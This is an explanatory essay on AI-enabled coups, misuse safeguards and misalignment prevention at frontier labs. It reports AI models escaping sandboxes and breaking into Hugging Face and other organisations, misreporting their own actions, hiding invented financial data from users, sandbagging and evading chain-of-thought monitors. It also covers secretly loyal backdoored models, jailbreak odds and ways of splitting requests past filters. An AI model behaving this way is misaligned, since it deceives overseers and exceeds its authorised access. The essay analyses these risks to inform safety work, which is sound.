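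*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

One possibility is AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one scenario, a government under threat of war hurries to replace soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has clearly specified which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders, with no soldiers there to refuse them.

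AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to build successors that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve that person. Those successors could pass the loyalty on to later generations, which an army might eventually buy and deploy. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can so far produce only simple, easily discovered deception of this kind. They think such deception could become much harder to detect if AI did most of the research and few people were left to notice.

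A small group might instead keep the best AI for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends. Such a model could plan propaganda, look for legal loopholes or take control of military robots. The group might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

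Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce such a group could command in 2030. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each could work nearly five times as many hours a year as a person, so together they would match between 5 million and 50 billion workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The estimates range from a quarter of that number to 2,500 times that number, so the calculation is little help in judging whether one company could outdo everyone else.

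These routes to power also need more than intelligence. The first two depend on governments and armies deploying AI in important positions, which they may do slowly and with extensive testing. The testers could have powerful AI of their own. If an army bought its systems from several independent suppliers, a secret loyalty built into one supplier's systems would not give that supplier control of the whole force. Davidson and colleagues recommend this and other safeguards, and think early action could make the risk very low.

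AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup, as some soldiers have. Barak doubts that a country should depend on this. An AI in a secret military facility has only the information its users give it, so it may not detect that its task is part of a coup. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens so they can keep watch on those in power. AI monitors could read far more documents than people can, and it would be easier to give them access to secret documents because a government could erase their memories afterwards.

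A coup leader would also have to trust the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who used AI to take over a country would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over instead. The leader would have given the AI control and removed the people who might have stopped it. This risk gives a careful leader good reason not to attempt a coup, but it will not deter one who wrongly believes the AI is loyal.

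### How a small lead could become decisive

If several groups have equally strong AI, they can limit one another. But recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Suppose two projects are each doubling the capability of their AI every six months, and one is six months ahead, so its AI is twice as capable as its rival's. When the leading AI reaches a capability level of 1, it takes over the research, and its capability starts to double every month. The rival's AI speeds up in the same way when it reaches that level. Both stop at 512 because of some physical limit.

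| Month | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 11 times |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 9 | 512 | 8 | 64 times |
| 12 | 512 | 64 | 8 times |
| 15 | 512 | 512 | None |

The leader's advantage grows from twofold to 64-fold and then disappears, although the rival reaches every level exactly six months later. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival can't undo. If progress never accelerated, the advantage would stay twofold until the leader reached the limit.

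MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to make a temporary advantage permanent. A country or company could claim sources of power that nobody has used yet, file patents on an enormous scale, or shape international rules in its own favour. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on weapons, and suggest that AI might find every submarine and mobile missile launcher of a nuclear rival, or make a missile defence that works, so that the rival could no longer threaten to strike back.

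Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that had superintelligence to itself to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spanish also relied on tens of thousands of local allies, so the conquest was less one-sided than the comparison suggests.

Critics doubt that a lead of months would be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others they cite think spies would soon copy any advance. New weapons must also be procured and produced, which may take longer than the lead lasts. These objections are strongest for weapons that need factories. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's AI project could come much sooner and extend the lead.

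The rival could also attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them complete dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war. A state might begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack data centres with software or, as a last resort, missiles. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

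Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find it implausible that threats of foreign sabotage would stop progress permanently rather than slow it down. Such threats could also lead to war. If projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The threats also offer little protection against a coup by a company's own managers, because foreign spies may not notice a secret loyalty in time.

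### Would an obedient superintelligence be safe?

Nielsen argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if people never lost control of it. He sees the basic problem as the power it would give to whoever directs it.

Nielsen's argument builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a technology that would devastate any civilisation that discovered it. He is especially concerned about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but one could exist. A superintelligence could find such a technology much sooner than people would and help people without expertise use it.

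Nielsen thinks that even if a well-aligned system might refuse to help with misuse, others would build systems that would help. Armies would want fewer restrictions, and so would many people who believe that AI should tell the truth about everything. People can also agree more easily on what counts as understanding the world than on which knowledge to withhold. Nielsen adds that alignment work can bring the danger sooner. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success drew enormous investment into AI.

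The AI researcher Steve Byrnes objects that a single superintelligence might dominate the world and stop anyone from building another, in which case its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen agrees that alignment is one of the things needed, but thinks companies will pay for it anyway because it makes their products better. He would put more effort into government, institutions and defences outside the companies. His answer depends on companies doing enough alignment work, which is doubtful if the hardest problems don't affect sales.

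Nielsen himself thinks the best reply is that society doesn't depend on refusals alone. It can also restrict laboratory equipment, check orders for genetic material and investigate suspicious groups, and superintelligence could help. People have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared. They repaired much of the damage to the ozone layer by agreeing to phase out the chemicals responsible, and they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects this approach to work well at first, but to fail if AI advances faster than institutions can adapt.

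Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life, and some scientists think immune systems might not recognise them. In 2024, researchers who had been working towards mirror life warned of the danger and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made such an organism. This was a success for foresight, but it was possible because few laboratories could attempt the work. If AI enabled a million people to do it, an agreement among scientists would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control the materials or monitor everyone who bought them.

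## How developers try to prevent misuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow broadly the same procedure before releasing a powerful model. They test it for dangerous abilities and compare the results with their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Then they choose the safeguards and decide who can use the model.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues describe how a developer can argue that a model is safe from misuse. The developer first works out how someone could use AI to cause severe harm and which abilities the AI would need. If the model lacks those abilities, the developer can argue that it is safe without special protection. If the model has them, the developer has to add safeguards and show that they hold up against a red team, people who play the part of attackers.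 Either argument, set out in a structured way with its evidence, is called a safety case. As models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, so they rely increasingly on the safeguards.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Testers want to know the most a model could do for an attacker, so they usually study a version that doesn't refuse requests. They give it expert-level questions, practical tasks and the tools an attacker would have. The resulting estimate of its abilities can easily be too low. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Such omissions can matter a lot. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success will solve it 89% of the time.

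An estimate of a model's capability can also be too high. The model may have seen the answers during training, and a good score on written questions may not help a beginner in a laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggested. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, making the estimate too low, which is called sandbagging. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it still lacks good ways to measure.

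### The three sets of thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Area | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
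|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps people with basic training create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2: replaces the rare specialists needed to develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
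| Cyberattacks | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research that improves AI recursively | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on improving AI at a similar cost |
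| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm |

All three companies define their thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a test result meets one. A test might show that a model helps beginners, but people can disagree about whether it helps them "significantly". Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will settle the question.

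For CB-2, Anthropic asks what a team could do with the model that it couldn't do with the best AI of 2023. If companies instead compared each new model with their rivals' latest products, every company could say that its own model added almost nothing, even as all the models became more dangerous.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and the company has not said in advance which level of cyber ability would require which safeguards. It has still responded to the danger by giving partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software. OpenAI has set such levels in advance. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, when the company's own staff and computers are exposed.

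### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. At that level, as OpenAI describes it, a model can break into well-defended systems remotely through unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so.

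Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of an operating system.

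These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes successful attacks on only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and applied the Critical label anyway. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

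OpenAI judged that those safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. Ordinary users get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers gets the full abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

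All the evidence in OpenAI's September announcement comes from OpenAI. In August, the company had promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra, but the announcement includes none of their results. The UK's AI Security Institute later published tests of an early version with the cyber filters switched off. The results support OpenAI's view that Astra is a capable attacker. But the decision to release Astra depends on whether the filters would stop a criminal, which tests without the filters cannot show.

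### Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2). For CB-1, Anthropic imagines an attacker with roughly an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, it imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities but would still have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. To reach CB-2, the model would have to replace that specialist all the way from designing a weapon to using it, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

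Concluding that a model has reached a threshold is the safer judgement, because a mistake only adds unnecessary safeguards. It is much harder to show that a model has not reached CB-2. Nobody can ethically test this by having a team build and release a new weapon, so testers have to assess parts of the task separately. If the model fails at some parts, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have elicited its full ability, and even a model that succeeds at every part may be unable to combine them.

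Anthropic reached both findings itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests one. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 triggers a review automatically. US and UK government testers have looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's filters, with direct access to the filters' scores. They were testing the safeguards that CB-1 requires, not the judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2.

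Anthropic revised the wording of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, four months before it released Opus 5.5. It says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind, which may well be true. But outsiders have trouble comparing a company's findings over time when it can change both the model and the threshold's definition.

Anthropic promises only somewhat more for CB-2 than for CB-1. For CB-1, it promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early. Separately, it recommends that the whole industry go much further and protect against well-funded attackers, probably including security that could stop most operations by the world's leading hacking agencies. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations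 on its own.

### How the safeguards work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into helping. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a person who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer.

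Developers therefore add filters, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and can cut off an answer while the main model is still writing it. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers that get past the refusals. The chance of getting a harmful answer falls to about 0.4% per attempt, or about 4% over ten attempts, but it rises to 57% over 200 attempts. These figures hold only if the refusals and the filter fail independently. A trick that gets past both would make the filter useless.

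Account monitoring limits how many attempts a malicious user can make, because a company can look for suspicious patterns across the user's conversations and close the account. But very few users are malicious, so even an accurate monitor will flag mostly innocent people. If 100 out of a million users are malicious, and a monitor flags 99% of them along with 1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. The company can't ban them all. In 2024, Anthropic proposed having a small, cheap model scan everything and a stronger one examine whatever looked suspicious. If the second check were equally accurate on the users already flagged, it would cut the number of innocent users flagged to about 100 and still catch 98 of the malicious ones.

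Staged access means giving the most dangerous abilities to a few vetted people before others get them, as OpenAI did with Astra. This gives defenders time to fix their systems. Its weak point is the vetting, which an attacker can get around by stealing a trusted user's account or posing as a security company.

These measures work only while the developer controls the model's weights, or parameters. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without filters or monitoring and train away its refusals. Anthropic's security plans include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, granting access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Shah and colleagues also want society to prepare, for example by using AI to strengthen the defences of important systems before attackers have similar abilities.

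### More capable models

More capable models can be better at refusing harmful requests because they understand more of what a user is trying to do. Astra's failure rate on the jailbreak tests was about a fifth of Sol's. But if each successful jailbreak of Astra could do ten times as much damage, the total expected harm would still be about twice Sol's.

A small filter may miss a dangerous request that is written in a code the main model understands, or one that is split into harmless-looking parts. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 split up their requests in this way. Developers can respond with detectors that read the main model's internal activity and with monitoring across several conversations. OpenAI uses both for Astra, though it applies the cross-conversation monitoring to users it considers high-risk.

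AI can also find weaknesses in filters. Anthropic built an automated red team and compared it with people who had competed for rewards between April and September 2026 by trying to break its biological weapons filters. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. It needed one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it hopes such methods will keep it ahead of even state-backed groups with large teams.

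A system that finds weaknesses in filters lets developers test a filter thoroughly before relying on it, but a state could build a similar system to attack the filters. Developers still have an advantage because they can test in private, while an attacker has to use accounts that the company can watch and close.

### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, filters, account monitoring and staged access stop working, and users can cheaply remove the model's refusals. Protecting the weights from theft also becomes pointless. The developer can't undo the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

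A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to rely on safeguards it applies beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks instead of just removing its refusals. It can also retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, test the result, and keep the weights private if the retrained version is too dangerous. Other developers don't have to take either measure, and open models are only months behind closed ones on average, so the safeguards on a leading model mostly delay misuse.

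### When the developer or its government is the misuser

The developer controls the safeguards described so far, so they are much weaker against the people who run the company. Staff often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and senior staff may be able to switch off the monitoring. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has explicitly not covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that many people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak.

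Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even employees with the highest level of access from using AI to cause a catastrophe, with controls that also apply to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. These records would help only if someone not involved in the wrongdoing could read them and had the power to act.

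A government can be even harder to stop. It can offer a company contracts, pass laws or make threats to get a model with fewer restrictions. A company can refuse, and in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists a clash with the US Department of War among the decisions that reflect well on the company. But a refusal achieves little if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor. Protecting weights from foreign spies doesn't help either, because the government can obtain the model openly.

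### Who grades the companies

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds, run the tests, and decide whether they have passed. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the 2025 version an improvement but argues that it commits OpenAI to little, because it generally doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a firm promise to pause, and Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

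The Financial Times reported that in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The clearest example of outside review concerns AI research rather than weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, which METR then reviewed with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic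 based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

The case supports the critics in one respect. Anthropic had revised this threshold in April and again in July, and METR, an outside reviewer, published doubts before the company announced that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic also gave METR the access it needed to form those doubts, and it reported the result to investors despite having a strong incentive to look safe to them. Similarly, OpenAI labelled Astra Critical when a milder label would have spared it delays and restrictions. Both companies graded themselves and still gave inconvenient grades, although outsiders can see only the grades that companies publish.

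Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. It has promised outside reviews in some circumstances, and its policy bars it from choosing reviewers with a financial interest in the company. If it ever justifies a risky release mainly by citing the risks of competitors' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees its decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared standards under which every company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a set level of capability. The leaders left open who would enforce the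 standards.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but they still define their own risk thresholds. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice.

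## How developers try to prevent misalignment

Developers design safeguards against misuse to stop dangerous users, but to prevent misalignment they have to allow for the model itself working against the safeguards. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The first is to train the model to pursue the intended goals, and the second is to limit the harm if that training fails by monitoring the model and restricting its access, roughly as a company protects itself against disloyal staff. They expect research on models' internal workings to strengthen both lines, and a safety case to bring together the evidence that the model is safe.

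OpenAI uses similar layers but changes how much it relies on each as a model moves from training to use. During training, when OpenAI knows least about the model's goals, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computer environments that the model shouldn't be able to leave. Once employees and customers use the model, it needs wider access, so safety depends more on its alignment.

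### Training for the intended behaviour

Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The developer may reward the wrong thing, as in the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed. Or the rewards may be right, but the model learns something else that earns the same rewards. For example, if the users in the training examples are nearly always right, a model can score equally well by telling the truth or by agreeing with the user, and the two behaviors differ only when a user is wrong.

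For the first problem, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge an AI's output. In a debate, for instance, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. A judge who couldn't have found the flaws then only has to decide whether they are real. For the second problem, they propose robust training, in which developers find situations where the model behaves badly and add them to its training.

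Better training can make models keep more reliably to what they are authorised to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this improvement in GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI changed both the text the model learned from and how it graded the model's work in reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by trial and error.

The next version reversed some of this progress. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it could also continue without asking permission, or use outside tools when that might be unsafe. The two changes may be connected, since training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle.

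All such training depends on someone recognising bad behaviour. If the judges of a superhuman system did no better than the overseers in Engels and colleagues' games, training could reward the system for convincing them rather than for being right.

### Testing before release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding problems in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems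 and to reward the right behaviour in further training.

This is good evidence that alignment tests can catch a real problem, and that a company will sometimes give up a release because of one. A retrained version that passes will be harder to judge, because it may have become more honest or may only have learned to do well on those tests. Tests not used in the retraining would help show which happened.

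Tests can also miss rare failures. If 10,000 test runs produce no failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million real tasks would produce about 30,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs.

More capable models are also better at recognising tests, so their good behaviour may not carry over to real use. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training advanced models, described in the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which a model can't proceed. But if developers track this by reading what a model writes, they will miss a model that suspects it is being tested and doesn't write that down.

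### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to tell two kinds of activity apart, such as those behind honest and dishonest answers. The probe can then flag dishonesty even when the answer looks innocent.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden goal, while the team that could only exchange messages with the model did not. The exercise doesn't show how much the successful teams could have learned from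 interpretability alone, because the training data also contained strong clues. The teams also knew there was something to find.

Probes learn from examples that people have labelled, so they may miss a kind of deception that nobody thought to include. This becomes more likely if a system starts to reason in concepts that people don't have. Developers could also make a probe unreliable by using it in training. If they reward a model whenever the probe detects no deception, the model may learn to produce the same behaviour through internal activity that the probe doesn't detect.

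### Monitoring and Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the procedure. Classifiers check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If they find something suspicious, AI investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. These checks add an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

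To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July. The system faced a fairer test in September, when a model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the internet. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

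In September the alert came after the model had reached the internet, so monitoring limited the failure but didn't prevent it. A response within 18 minutes is quick enough if an attack takes 30 hours, but would be too slow against a more capable system that needed only ten minutes.

Much of the monitoring also depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts or answers. A model that writes that it is going to cheat is easy to catch. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders never see the chain of thought during training, because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan might keep following such plans but stop mentioning them.

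OpenAI says Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the change a "substantial decrease". Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The company concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

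The decline in monitorability makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, producing 800 flags, while Astra received 400. If the monitor also caught 80% of Astra's cases, Astra misbehaved 500 times. If it caught only half, Astra misbehaved 800 times, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. The problem is smaller if the monitor can recognise misbehaviour from actions alone.

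Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. Other researchers worry more about Astra's design than about its present reasoning. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

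### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

None of these layers is reliable alone, so a developer needs a safety case to show that together they are good enough. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for advanced AI, mainly to cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

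In a safety case against misalignment, developers can argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that it would not try to, or that the safeguards would stop it. As with misuse, the first argument stops working as models become more capable. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be capable of causing a catastrophe and might also deliberately underperform on tests or undermine its monitors. The developer of such a model can't simply trust its test results.

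In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its September guidelines extended safety cases to the training of frontier models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it had made safety cases part of its process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

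Developers can underestimate the risk of misalignment even when every study they rely on reports its own results correctly, because the studies may share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But they may all rest on the same assumption, for example about how training shapes a model's character. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 10%, a hundred times higher.

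### Learning from each system before building the next

OpenAI has long planned to learn from each system it deploys before it builds a stronger one. It explained in a 2023 post that it would release less powerful versions first, to reduce the number of situations where people have only one chance to get it right. Real use reveals problems that nobody predicted, and the company can correct them while the stakes are low.

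OpenAI used this strategy with a model it trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though a stricter judge might have disagreed about one case, in which the model had tried to get into other employees' computing environments.

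The strategy works only if failures appear early, stay small and resemble the later, more dangerous ones. Failures often appear early, but someone has to notice them and understand what they mean. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged more than two months before the attack itself. Outsiders can't help interpret failures they don't hear about, and OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In September 2026 the company promised regular reports on misaligned behaviour. In one of the first six, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user.

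The failures so far have been small enough to survive, although OpenAI's agents have broken into several real organisations, including Australia's public health insurance system. Later ones may not be, because each generation of models has greater abilities and often more access when it first fails.

The hardest question is whether early failures resemble later ones. The new monitoring caught the September escape because it was similar enough to the July one. But a weak system has no reason to attempt a takeover that would certainly fail, so developers can learn little from its good behaviour about what a system with a real chance of success would do.

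OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. It has since held back a model and paused training. In September 2026 it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The blogger Zvi doubts that companies will keep applying lessons about human oversight under competition. He argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that they will take people out of the loop once those people no longer add anything to the result.

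### Having AI do the alignment research

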